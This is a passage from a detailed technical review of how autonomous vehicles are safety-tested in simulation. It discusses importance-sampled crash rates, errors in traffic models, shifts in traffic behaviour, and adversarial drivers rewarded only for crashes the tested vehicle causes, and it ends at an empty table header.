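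The trained traffic made crashes 20,000 times more common but reduced the number of episodes needed by a factor of only about 2,000. Crashes with unequal weights carry less information than the same number of ordinary crashes, so the tester needs more of them. The 91,000 adversarial episodes would contain about 290 crashes, compared with about 30 in the 190 million plain episodes.

To check the estimate, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain episodes. These would contain about 37 crashes, giving the check a standard error of roughly 16%. Their speed comparison counts the evaluation episodes but not the training. However, the same traffic gave an accurate estimate for a second vehicle model without retraining, again about a thousand times faster than plain sampling. Across their experiments, they report speedups of a thousand to a hundred thousand times.

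### What "unbiased" means

Papers on this method often call its estimates unbiased. Feng and colleagues (2023) define this as having the same expected value as an estimate from plain sampling in the naturalistic environment. An unbiased estimate is therefore correct on average for the chosen traffic model. The weights correct for making the traffic more dangerous, but not for errors in the traffic model.

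The 2021 environment shows how much the traffic model holds fixed. Its data came from large driving studies in Michigan. Feng and colleagues kept only highway driving in daylight, on dry roads, at 20 to 40 metres per second, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. Every second, each simulated vehicle chose a lane change or one of 31 accelerations, with probabilities based on how often the recorded drivers had done the same in similar positions. All the vehicles chose simultaneously and independently.

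Across 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, the speeds and the gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings, but this is little evidence that the simulation reproduces rare, dangerous manoeuvres accurately. Even an unbiased estimate from this environment applies only to dry highways in daylight.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues went further, writing that results from the naturalistic environment can represent real-world safety because the environment is built entirely from driving data. That argument depends on the quality of the data and the model, and the mathematics of importance sampling neither supports nor refutes it.

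### Matching Michigan's crash rate

Liu and colleagues tune the human errors in their traffic model against crash statistics. At each step, a simulated driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, which can cause a dangerous cut-in, a crash during a left turn or a conflict at a roundabout. They base the errors on a US government survey of crash causes, which attributes 41% of crashes to recognition failures, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor vehicle control and 7% to sleep-related factors.

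The tuning gives each type of error i a multiplier, Iᵢ, which raises or lowers its probability. The simulated rate of crash type k is then

R̂ₖ = Σ Aₖᵢ · Iᵢ

where Aₖᵢ is the number of crashes of type k that error i currently causes. The method looks for the multipliers that bring these rates as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose that, in the simulation, overlooking the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end crashes per million miles, and overlooking a car alongside causes 0.2 rear-end crashes and 0.5 sideswipes. The real rates are 0.9 rear-end crashes and 0.75 sideswipes. Making the second error 1.5 times as common raises sideswipes to 0.75 and the rear-end crashes it causes to 0.3. That leaves 0.6 rear-end crashes for the first error, so its multiplier is 0.6. Doubling how often an error happens doesn't exactly double the crashes it causes, so Liu and colleagues limit each multiplier to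 between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat the calculation.

In Part II of their study, Liu and colleagues report that the tuned traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real Michigan rate of 3.00 in crash data for 2016 to 2021. The simulated mix of crash types and locations also closely resembled Ann Arbor's. They say this confirms the traffic model's fidelity, but the tuning was designed to reproduce crash statistics, so the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. A match with crash data from years left out of the tuning would be stronger evidence.

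The benchmark also doesn't match the simulated roads. The simulator reproduces Mcity, a small test site at the University of Michigan with three roundabouts, six sets of traffic lights and a 1,000-foot main road. The tested vehicle's operational design domain was urban driving at up to 30 miles per hour, by day and in fair weather. A statewide crash rate also covers motorways, night driving and snow. Liu and colleagues had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with their simulation.

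### Testing Autoware

The tested car ran Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. It drove laps of the simulated Mcity site, and each lap ended when the car finished or crashed. Sun and colleagues had tested the same system with TeraSim, and their results differ noticeably from those of the Driving Intelligence Test.

| | Sun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
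|---|---|---|
| Episodes | About 6,000 | About 3,500 |
| Autoware crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human crashes per million miles, for comparison | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Autoware's rate relative to the human rate | About 2,000 times | About 1,000 times |

The relative rate halved, mostly because the human benchmark changed. Autoware's own estimated crash rate was 28% lower in the Driving Intelligence Test, while the human rate used for comparison was 61% higher. The lower benchmark, 1.86, is close to the 1.9 that Feng and colleagues give for average US drivers, and the higher one is for Michigan. A claim such as "a thousand times worse than a human driver" therefore depends a good deal on which drivers the tester chooses. Autoware is far less safe than a human driver under either benchmark, but for a vehicle close to human performance, the choice of benchmark could change whether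 it looks safer or more dangerous than a human.

The crash rate is also for an older version of the software. Liu and colleagues had already reported the same figure in the first version of their paper, in May 2025.

Both tests gave Autoware the exact positions of the surrounding vehicles instead of making it detect them with cameras and lidar. The results therefore measure how well it plans and controls its movements, and leave out crashes caused by failures to detect something. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and name the realism of simulated sensors and of long-term human behaviour as the main gaps between their simulation and real roads.

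The Driving Intelligence Test also found specific faults:

- When another car slightly intruded on its path at a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new route and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions. The developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it.
- When Autoware had the right of way, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver who was about to pull out. It reacted only once the other car was in its path, which caused several crashes at roundabouts.
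- While turning left on a green light, it stopped in the middle of an intersection to let a car on the crossing road go first, although that car had a red light. Its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account.

Two of these faults made the car stop where it shouldn't, without necessarily causing a crash. An episode without a crash adds nothing to the crash rate, so Liu and colleagues would have missed both faults if they had looked only at the estimate. Both also involve behaviour that a model of a human driver is unlikely to show, so the surrogate can't reveal them. They probably turned up because Autoware makes such mistakes often enough to appear in a few thousand laps.

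Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware on the Mcity track. The other vehicles existed only in the simulator, which tracked the real car's movements and sent it the positions of the simulated traffic. In one run, a simulated car ran a red light. The Lincoln braked but still hit it, and Liu and colleagues think a more cautious response could have avoided the crash. They ran only a few laps, to show that the method works on a track.

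Autoware crashes so often that plain sampling could also have measured its crash rate. At three crashes per thousand miles, it would take about 33,000 miles to record 100 crashes, enough for a standard error of 10%. That is about 2,200 hours of driving at an average of 15 miles per hour, while the Driving Intelligence Test ran for 936 hours on several cloud servers. Adversarial traffic would save the most driving for a vehicle as safe as the average Michigan driver, which would need 33 million miles of plain sampling for the same precision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the only commercial system in the study, took the Behavioral Competency Test but not the Driving Intelligence Test, so Liu and colleagues have no crash-rate estimate for it.

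## Does a crash-rate estimate survive a change in traffic?

A simulated crash rate can be wrong for two reasons. The tester may have run too few episodes, or the traffic model, P0, may differ from the traffic the vehicle meets on the road, P1. Running more episodes reduces the first error but not the second. An estimate with a standard error of 3% can therefore still be wrong by a factor of two or ten.

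### Sampling error and model error

P0 can be wrong even if traffic never changes, because the modeller has to fit it to a limited number of recordings. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, split the variance of a crash-rate estimate p̂ into two parts:

Var(p̂) = Var(E[p̂ | θ̂]) + E[Var(p̂ | θ̂)]

Here θ̂ stands for the fitted parameters of the traffic model. The first part, input uncertainty, is the variation from fitting the model to different recordings of the same traffic. The second part, simulation uncertainty, comes from the random choice of simulated episodes. A tester who treats the fitted model as exact calculates a confidence interval from the second part alone.

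Huang and colleagues measured the consequences on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds 5. That probability is about 3 in ten million. They fitted the curve's mean and spread to a sample, estimated the probability by importance sampling, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. Intervals that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time contained it only 2% of the time when the sample had 100 values, 6% with 1,000 and 19% with 10,000. Intervals that also allowed for input uncertainty contained it about 95% of the time at all three sample sizes, but with 100 values they were 160 times as wide.

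The effect is so large because the probability of a rare event is very sensitive to the fitted parameters. In this problem, a spread that is 10% too large makes the estimate nearly ten times too high.

### How far can the rate move?

Total variation distance is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible episode x, add up the sizes of these differences, and halve the sum:

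TV(P0, P1) = ½ Σ |P1(x) − P0(x)|

Because the probabilities in each distribution add up to one, whatever some episodes gain, others must lose. The distance is the total amount gained.

Let p0 and p1 be the crash probabilities of the same tested vehicle in the two kinds of traffic. The difference p1 − p0 is the sum of P1(x) − P0(x) over the episodes that end in a crash. It is largest if every episode that gained probability ends in a crash and no episode that lost probability does, in which case it equals the whole distance. The same argument works for a fall in the crash rate, so

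|p1 − p0| ≤ TV(P0, P1)

This bound hardly helps when crashes are rare. If p0 is one in a million and the distance is one in a thousand, p1 can be as high as 0.001001, about a thousand times p0. Two kinds of traffic that close together would look almost identical in most comparisons. To guarantee that the crash rate at most doubles, the tester would have to show that the distance is no more than one in a million. That would take many millions of recorded episodes of the new traffic, about as many as counting the crashes directly.

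In a hypothetical example of such a shift, a vehicle has three weaknesses, and the number of wrong-way drivers it meets rises from 2 to 10 per million miles.

| Event | Chance of a crash | Events per million miles, P0 | Crashes, P0 | Events per million miles, P1 | Crashes, P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cut-in | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Sudden stop ahead | 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
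| Wrong-way driver | 25% | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | 3.5 |

The crash rate more than doubles, although the vehicle is the same and only eight miles in a million differ. If each mile is one episode, the total variation distance is 8 in a million, and the upper bound is 9.5 crashes per million miles. The actual rate is lower because the vehicle avoids three quarters of the extra wrong-way drivers.

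A billion simulated miles under P0 would produce about 1,500 crashes and an estimate of 1.5 per million miles, with a standard error of under 3%. The estimate would still be wrong after the change in traffic, or if the original count of wrong-way drivers was mistaken. A modeller with a million miles of recordings would have a 14% chance of seeing no wrong-way drivers, and would then estimate a crash rate of 1.0. A modeller who saw exactly two could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true number of wrong-way drivers per million miles was between about 0.2 and 7.2, which puts the crash rate between 1.1 and 2.8.

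An adversary could find the wrong-way weakness in either kind of traffic, because the vehicle fails in a quarter of its encounters with wrong-way drivers. But a developer could not tell from the adversary's crashes whether the rate was 1.5 or 3.5. The difference in traffic also affects which weakness the developer should repair first, because all three cause equal numbers of crashes under P0, while wrong-way drivers cause 71% of crashes under P1.

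### When the model never had the right tail

P0 can also have the wrong shape, so that it matches ordinary driving but gives the wrong probability for extreme manoeuvres. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why simulators fitted to real traffic rarely produce realistic crash rates.

They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. They then divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and examined how often the result was large. Many traffic models assume that such errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which large errors are extremely rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues instead fitted what they call a shifted power law:

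δ(s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

Here δ(s) is the probability of an error larger than s standard deviations, a sets the scale, and k is a negative number that determines how slowly the probability falls. For the Waymo data, a is 4.11 and k is −0.23. The formula gives a probability of about 3% for errors beyond five standard deviations and 0.5% for errors beyond ten. Under a normal distribution, those probabilities would be about 6 in ten million and practically zero.

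Across recordings from the United States, Europe and China, errors beyond five standard deviations occurred on average about 71,000 times as often as the Gaussian model predicted, but only 0.88 times as often as the power law predicted. The Laplace and Student's t distributions, which also have heavier tails than the Gaussian, were each wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

Chen, Huang and colleagues then used both models to control simulated traffic. With the Gaussian model, human-driven vehicles had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced about 70. The power-law model produced 3.1 crashes per million miles. For autonomous vehicles, the power-law model produced 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with a real range of 0.6 to 1.0. The Gaussian model again produced far too few.

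The evidence that the Gaussian model fails is convincing, but the evidence for the power law's crash rate is weaker. Judging from the reported significance test, the figure of 3.1 seems to come from about four crashes. That few crashes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one to eight per million miles, so the match with the real rate is only a check on the order of magnitude.

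The bell curve's shape may not be the only problem. If the comparison was with a standard bell curve, a ratio of 71,000 means that about 4% of the errors were beyond five standard deviations. That is the most any distribution can have beyond five of its own standard deviations, and only a very artificial one reaches it. The network must therefore have predicted too small a standard deviation in at least some of the datasets. A Gaussian model with a better estimate of the spread would have done better, but its tail would still have been thin.

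Common measures of fit can hide errors of this size. Chen, Huang and colleagues report that the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the recordings is 0.423 for the Gaussian model and 0.198 for the power law. By that measure, the power law fits about twice as well, yet the two models' predictions for extreme manoeuvres differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

### Changes over time and between places

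The US road death rate shows how quickly traffic risk can change. It rose from about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2019 to nearly 1.4 in 2021, during the pandemic. By 2023 it was down to 1.26, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025, the second-lowest rate since records began in 1975. By the end of 2025, deaths had fallen for 15 quarters in a row.

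Deaths per mile rose by about a quarter within two years and took four more years to come back down. A tester who fitted a traffic model in 2019 and compared the vehicle with human drivers in 2021 could have had a 25% error from the difference in dates alone. Deaths per mile measure P0 only indirectly, since they also depend on speeds, seat belts, vehicle design and medical care. The return to the 2019 rate doesn't mean that people drive as they did in 2019, because fewer deaths from one cause may have offset more from another.

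Differences between places can be larger, as the human crash rates for Phoenix and San Francisco showed. Some, such as how often it rains, are easy to represent. Local habits, such as how much space drivers expect when they change lanes, are harder to describe with a single setting.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2021) varied these habits in two sets of simulations in *Quick Learner Automated Vehicle Adapting its Roadmanship to Varying Traffic Cultures*. In the first, they changed the traffic density, the number of cars and the number of adversarial drivers (from none to three). In the second, they mixed aggressive, normal and conservative drivers. An aggressive driver ignored how a lane change affected others and would force the car behind to brake at up to 2 m/s². A conservative driver gave weight to other cars' acceleration and would make the car behind brake at no more than 0.5 m/s².

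They trained the tested vehicle with meta-reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to adapt quickly to a new environment. Their more successful method used the vehicle's recent experience to infer what kind of traffic it was in, and adjusted its driving accordingly. After training in eight environments with different numbers of adversaries, the vehicle had no crashes in four new environments once it had adapted. A vehicle trained with a second method hardly adapted and still crashed often.

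Four new environments are too few to establish a low crash rate, and Zhang and colleagues drew them from the same family as the training environments. The study is more useful as a suggestion for testers, who could first draw a traffic culture at random and then draw drivers from it. They would get a range of crash rates instead of one average, and could easily identify a vehicle that does badly in only one culture.

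An adaptive vehicle also makes a single crash rate harder to interpret. If it needs experience with local traffic before it drives well, its first thousand miles in a city may be more dangerous than the next thousand. The tester would have to simulate the adaptation period as well as the driving that follows.

### How people behave around autonomous vehicles

The tested vehicle can change the traffic around it. A closed-loop simulator captures part of this response. For example, if an autonomous vehicle leaves a large gap, simulated drivers may move into it, as they would in front of a cautious human. But a model fitted to human traffic can't represent drivers who recognise a robotaxi and expect it to give way, or who learn over several months that it always does.

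Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for such a difference in recordings made by Waymo's cars. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 of one cutting in ahead of another human driver nearby.

| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
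| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The median gap ahead of a Waymo car was two metres shorter, but the shortest gaps, which are probably the most dangerous, were less common. These figures alone don't show whether the crash rate would go up or down. Shortening every gap in the model by two metres would match the median but overestimate how often the shortest gaps occur.

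Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the speeds as evidence that drivers approach autonomous vehicles faster and expect them to yield. But the car cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car behind it, so the gap was usually growing at that moment. The researchers could calculate a time-to-collision for only 61 of the 706 cases.

The study also can't establish why the gaps differ. Waymo's cars leave more room ahead, which gives other drivers more opportunities to cut in. The human comparison group included vehicles up to 75 metres away, which may have been in denser traffic. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their data come from particular American cities. They recommend that autonomous vehicles keep an extra two metres of space and that simulators use separate gap distributions for them. But other drivers may cut in differently when a vehicle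 keeps more space, so a model based on its old behaviour would need checking again.

Studies of drivers who follow autonomous vehicles often report shorter gaps too, but differ on whether these drivers are smoother or more erratic. According to Alhuraish and colleagues, a study of Waymo recordings found more erratic driving behind autonomous vehicles. According to *MetaFollower* (2024), research on Waymo data found smoother driving and longer times to collision, along with the shorter gaps. Jiao, Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond behavioural change* (2024) that factors other than changed behaviour may explain the shorter gaps. For example, if autonomous vehicles drove mostly on crowded streets, people would follow them closely even without noticing that they were autonomous.

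*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, separates these explanations. As the share of automated trucks rose, the time that drivers spent less than one second behind another vehicle fell from 13.9% to 7.7% of their following time. But drivers followed both cars and trucks as closely as before. That percentage fell because they spent more time behind trucks, where people leave more room.

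A modeller can correct a crash-rate estimate for a change in the mix of vehicles by changing how often each type appears in the model. If people start to behave differently towards the same vehicle, the modeller needs new recordings of that behaviour.

The evidence on pedestrians is mixed as well. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a French virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people crossed a simulated two-way street. They hesitated longer in front of autonomous vehicles, but when an autonomous vehicle in the near lane gave way, they tended to accept shorter gaps in front of conventional vehicles in the far lane. Respondents to an Australian online survey of 493 people said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an autonomous vehicle than in front of a human driver. The survey measured intentions and the experiment measured behaviour in a virtual street, so neither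 gives a probability that a modeller could use directly in P0.

The French result includes the danger that a pedestrian who steps out because an autonomous vehicle has stopped will be hit by a human driver in the next lane. The crash rate includes such a collision only if the tester's definition of failure covers crashes between other road users.

### Small changes, different failures

A shift in traffic can change both how often a situation occurs and the chance of a crash when it does. In the example with wrong-way drivers, the chance of a crash stayed at 25%, but a vehicle may handle a familiar danger well and fail when one detail is different.

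*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator, built to measure this effect. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA scenario and the other uses a modified version of it. It includes 17 new kinds of scenario, such as animals crossing the road, badly parked cars and roads blocked by hay bales. The routes average 219 metres, so it is usually clear which event caused a failure.

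They tested seven learned driving systems. The table gives the percentage of routes that each completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

| System | Standard scenarios | Changed scenarios | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
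| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |

The average fall was 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 was the best system in the standard scenarios, but TransFuser++ outperformed it in the changed ones.

PlanT 2.0 handled a standard construction site perfectly, but failed every time when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. The simulator gave PlanT 2.0 the exact positions of objects, so poor vision doesn't explain these failures. TransFuser++ failed completely when the researchers removed the sign. The two systems had apparently learned to change lanes in response to different parts of the construction site, rather than to avoid whatever was blocking the road.

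Scores fell most in scenarios that required unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In these scenarios, the four strongest systems lost an average of 53.6% on a combined score for driving quality and success, compared with 7.2% in scenarios where they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. All four crashed into a wall across the road, and in most cases the wall had a life-size picture of a road on it.

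In CARLA's standard scenarios, emergency vehicles sometimes take the right of way from the tested vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced them with ordinary cars that did the same thing, a change that resembles a shift in driver behaviour. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 then had noticeably more collisions. A traffic model that counted both cases as "another vehicle takes the right of way" would have rated them equally dangerous.

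Gerstenecker and colleagues chose these changes to expose weaknesses and didn't estimate how often they occur, so the 22.8% fall in success is not a forecast for any city. Their measure of success also covers more than crashes, and they say that results in CARLA may not transfer to real roads. A rule-based driver they had extended to handle the new scenarios succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. This shows that nearly all the routes could be completed, but comparing that driver with systems that had never seen the scenarios isn't fair.

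### Correcting the estimate

The most direct way to handle a change in traffic is to refit the model. Liu and colleagues tuned theirs until it matched Michigan crash statistics, and a tester could repeat this for each new place and year. But refitting requires new data, and the rarest events take longest to measure. It also works best for changes that are unrelated to the tested vehicle. Traffic cameras can count wrong-way drivers before a robotaxi service opens, but they can't record how people will react to the robotaxis. Recordings of other companies' autonomous vehicles would help only if people react to those vehicles in the same way.

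If the tester knows P1, there may be no need to run the simulations again. Suppose the episodes came from a density q(x), which may be P0 itself or an importance sampler. The same crashes give an estimate for the new traffic if the tester replaces the old density in each weight with the new one:

p̂1 = (1/N) Σ 1{crash} · p1(x)/q(x)

Here p1(x) is the density of episode x under P1. In the wrong-way example, ten million miles of plain simulation under P0 would produce about five crashes of each type. Each wrong-way crash counts five times, because wrong-way drivers are five times as common under P1. The reweighted total is 5 + 5 + 25 = 35 crashes in ten million miles, which is the correct 3.5 per million. The standard error rises from 26% to 33% of the estimate, because most of the total comes from five crashes.

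Reweighting the original simulations fails if none of them contained wrong-way drivers, because there are no such cases to reweight. It also works poorly when many small decisions change at once, such as every driver accepting slightly shorter gaps, because the weights then become very unequal.

Huang and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting to measure input uncertainty. Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of collecting new data by reusing the data at hand:

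1. Draw a new sample from the original recordings, allowing repeats, and fit the traffic model to it.
2. Reweight the existing simulations to match the newly fitted model, and calculate the crash rate.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

The procedure needs no new simulations. Huang and colleagues applied it to a lane-change test in which a car cuts in at about 30 metres per second, using 12,304 recorded lane changes and 100,000 simulations. The upper end of the new interval was roughly 1.5 times as high as that of the ordinary interval, which ignores input uncertainty. Running more simulations narrowed the ordinary interval but left the new one almost unchanged.

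The bootstrap can't reveal an error that all the refitted models share. Huang and colleagues assume that the true traffic distribution belongs to the family they fit. If a bell curve is fitted to driving errors with a heavy tail, all thousand refitted models will also be bell curves, and the interval may be far too low. The bootstrap also uses only the original recordings, so the interval reflects uncertainty about past traffic but not any later change.

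### Worst cases over a set of models

A tester who doesn't know P1 can calculate the highest crash rate among all distributions within a chosen distance of P0. Statisticians call this distributionally robust evaluation. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) derives such worst cases for rare events in general and uses fire insurance claims as an example.

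One common measure of distance is the KL divergence. If p is the crash probability under P0 and δ is the largest divergence allowed, the worst-case probability y satisfies

y · ln(y/p) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)) = δ

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find worst-case probabilities for a learning system. When y is small, the left side is close to y · (ln(y/p) − 1). If p is one in a million and δ is 0.01, y is about 0.0016, because 0.0016 × (ln 1,600 − 1) is roughly 0.01. The worst-case crash rate is therefore about 1,600 times the original rate.

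A divergence of 0.01 is optimistic. The best-fitting model of Chen, Huang and colleagues differed from the recordings by 0.198, and that was for single accelerations, not whole episodes. To guarantee that the crash rate at most doubles, δ would have to be about 0.0000004, which is too small to verify from ordinary traffic recordings.

The bound is so pessimistic because, in the solution that Birghila and colleagues derive, the worst-case traffic makes all episodes that end in a crash more likely by the same factor and all others slightly less likely. This is equivalent to drawing about 1.6 episodes in every thousand from the perfect importance sampler, which produces only crashes, and the rest from ordinary traffic. In effect, the worst case is an adversary with full knowledge of the vehicle's weaknesses and a limit on how often it can attack. Real traffic changes mostly for reasons unrelated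 to one vehicle's weaknesses.

The bound on the crash rate is loose even when the limit on KL divergence exactly matches the change in traffic. In the wrong-way example, the KL divergence between the two kinds of traffic is about 0.000008 per mile. With the limit set to that value, the worst-case rate is 8.7 crashes per million miles, compared with the actual 3.5.

The size of the possible rise depends on the measure of distance. Under the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability, a limit of 0.01 allows the crash probability to rise from one in a million to about 100 in a million, compared with about 1,600 in a million under KL. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proves a related result about extreme values such as wind speeds and insurance losses. No matter how small the KL limit is, some of the allowed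 distributions have unrealistically heavy tails, and the worst-case average loss can be infinite. The paper recommends Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL as a special case, with the parameter chosen to keep the worst-case tail closer to the original.

These worst cases can also be too optimistic, because the KL and chi-squared calculations leave out any behaviour to which P0 gives zero probability. The Wasserstein distance can include such behaviour because it measures how far outcomes have to move. But Birghila and colleagues find that the worst-case tail under this distance depends on the chosen limit and scale, and hardly at all on the original model. To use it in a driving test, the tester would also have to define how far apart two traffic episodes are.

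A tester could instead use a less general method and set a plausible range for each kind of event. For the example vehicle, the tester might allow 50 to 200 severe cut-ins, 500 to 2,000 sudden stops, and up to 10 wrong-way drivers per million miles. The crash rate would then lie between 0.5 and 4.5 per million miles. People can debate these ranges and measure some of them, which is hard to do with a KL limit of 0.01. But the result covers only the listed events, and it assumes that the vehicle's chance of crashing in each one stays the same.

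### Do adversarial results go stale?

O'Kelly and colleagues defend their method by arguing that it can still find dangerous scenarios when P0 is wrong, including some that verification methods might miss because those methods blame someone else. In the wrong-way example, a sampler that learned to produce more wrong-way drivers would reveal the 25% crash probability whether there were two or ten such drivers per million miles. The tester could later combine that figure with a new count of wrong-way drivers.

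This is a good defence of the search, but accepting it means giving up the original crash-rate estimate. The defence also depends on how wrong P0 is. O'Kelly and colleagues kept their sampler close to the fitted drivers, so it was unlikely to find a failure that required very different driving. It also could not have found PlanT 2.0's dependence on traffic cones, because it never changed the objects on the road.

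Failures found by adversarial traffic are less sensitive to a change in traffic than a crash-rate estimate is. If a car ignores pedestrians until they step off the kerb, it will do so in any city and any year, as long as the software and the situation are the same. A change in traffic affects how often that situation occurs, but a recording of the failure is still evidence of the weakness.

But the software rarely stays the same for long. In experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, a car that had learned to avoid its newest adversary became vulnerable to older ones again. Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker that caused crashes by exploiting a vehicle's fixed driving policy, then let the vehicle adapt. After the software changes, an old recording shows only what the previous version did.

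Some adversarial results also depend on P0 directly. Adaptive stress testing penalises unusual behaviour, so it needs a model of what is usual. If pedestrians become more willing to step in front of autonomous vehicles, the most likely failure may change, even though the old one is still possible. Results found with a penalty for breaking traffic laws also depend on local behaviour, since drivers in one city may routinely break a law that drivers in another obey.

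A search that finds no crashes is the result most likely to become outdated when traffic changes. An adversary that controls only the acceleration of nearby cars may fail to cause a crash because the vehicle handles those cars well. This is no evidence that the vehicle can handle wrong-way drivers, animals or a construction site without cones. When a new kind of behaviour appears on the road, the tester has to add it to the adversary's possible actions and repeat the search.

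## Do failures found by adversaries matter on real roads?

An unrestricted adversary can simply ram the tested vehicle. Wachi pointed out that this teaches developers very little, and it may even mislead them. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes a hostile simulated driver that caused 1,392 collisions. It warns that such a driver makes safe situations look extremely dangerous and so suggests weaknesses that aren't real, which could hold back development. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, add that adversaries that ignore normal driving produce counter-intuitive crashes, such as two cars colliding rear to rear, and therefore misleading safety reports. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) notes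 more generally that scenarios in which a simulated system fails may never happen in the real world.

Researchers usually respond by making the adversary more "realistic", but they use that word for several different requirements.

### Four requirements for a useful failure

| Requirement | Question | A crash that fails it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Can real vehicles and people move like this? | A lorry stops dead from 80 km/h | Tyres, brakes and mass |
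| Humanlike | Would a real road user behave like this? | A driver chases the tested vehicle across three lanes to hit it | Recorded traffic, or a theory of human error |
| Avoidable | Could the tested vehicle have prevented it? | The tested vehicle is waiting in a queue when a car runs into it from behind | The space and time available, and the assumed reactions |
| The tested vehicle's fault | Did the tested vehicle break a rule? | Another driver runs a red light | Traffic law, or a formal version of it |

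A crash can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A child who runs out from between parked cars two metres ahead is behaving as a real child might, but no car can stop in time. When a simulated car ran a red light in front of the Lincoln that Liu and colleagues tested, the simulated car was at fault, but the Lincoln might have avoided the crash by responding more cautiously.

Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on how far back the analysis starts. A car that follows too closely may be unable to avoid hitting the car ahead once that car brakes, although it could have prevented the crash by leaving more space ten seconds earlier.

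Wachi rewards the adversary for ordinary driving, and Chen and colleagues penalize it for breaking traffic law. Both methods restrain the adversary, but neither checks whether the tested vehicle could have avoided the crash.

### Rewarding only crashes that are the vehicle's fault

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, made the adversary's reward depend on who was at fault. The adversary was one extra car on a simulated three-lane highway. The tested vehicle had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and a separate safety check could replace its more dangerous actions. The adversary received a reward when the tested vehicle caused a collision with any other car, even if the adversary wasn't in the crash.

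They assigned fault by three rules:

- If neither car is on a lane marking, the car behind is at fault, and it should have braked hard.
- If a car changes lanes and hits a car in the lane it is entering, the car changing lanes is at fault, and it should have abandoned the change.
- If two cars move into the middle lane from opposite sides, the one coming from the left is mainly at fault, as in Chinese traffic law. It too should have abandoned the change.

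The reward then depended on whether the car at fault had made this last effort to avoid the crash.

| Car at fault | Reward if it made no effort | Reward if it made an effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tested vehicle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tested vehicle, mainly | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Another car, mainly | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Another car | −1 | −0.5 |

The attacker also lost 0.05 at every step, which encouraged it to act quickly. After training it, Zhang and colleagues ran a million episodes with the attacker and a million without it at each of three traffic densities. Each episode lasted up to 200 seconds. The table totals the crashes by who was at fault.

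| Cars on the road | Tested vehicle at fault, no attacker | Tested vehicle at fault, with attacker | Of these, no effort to avoid | Another car at fault despite an effort, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
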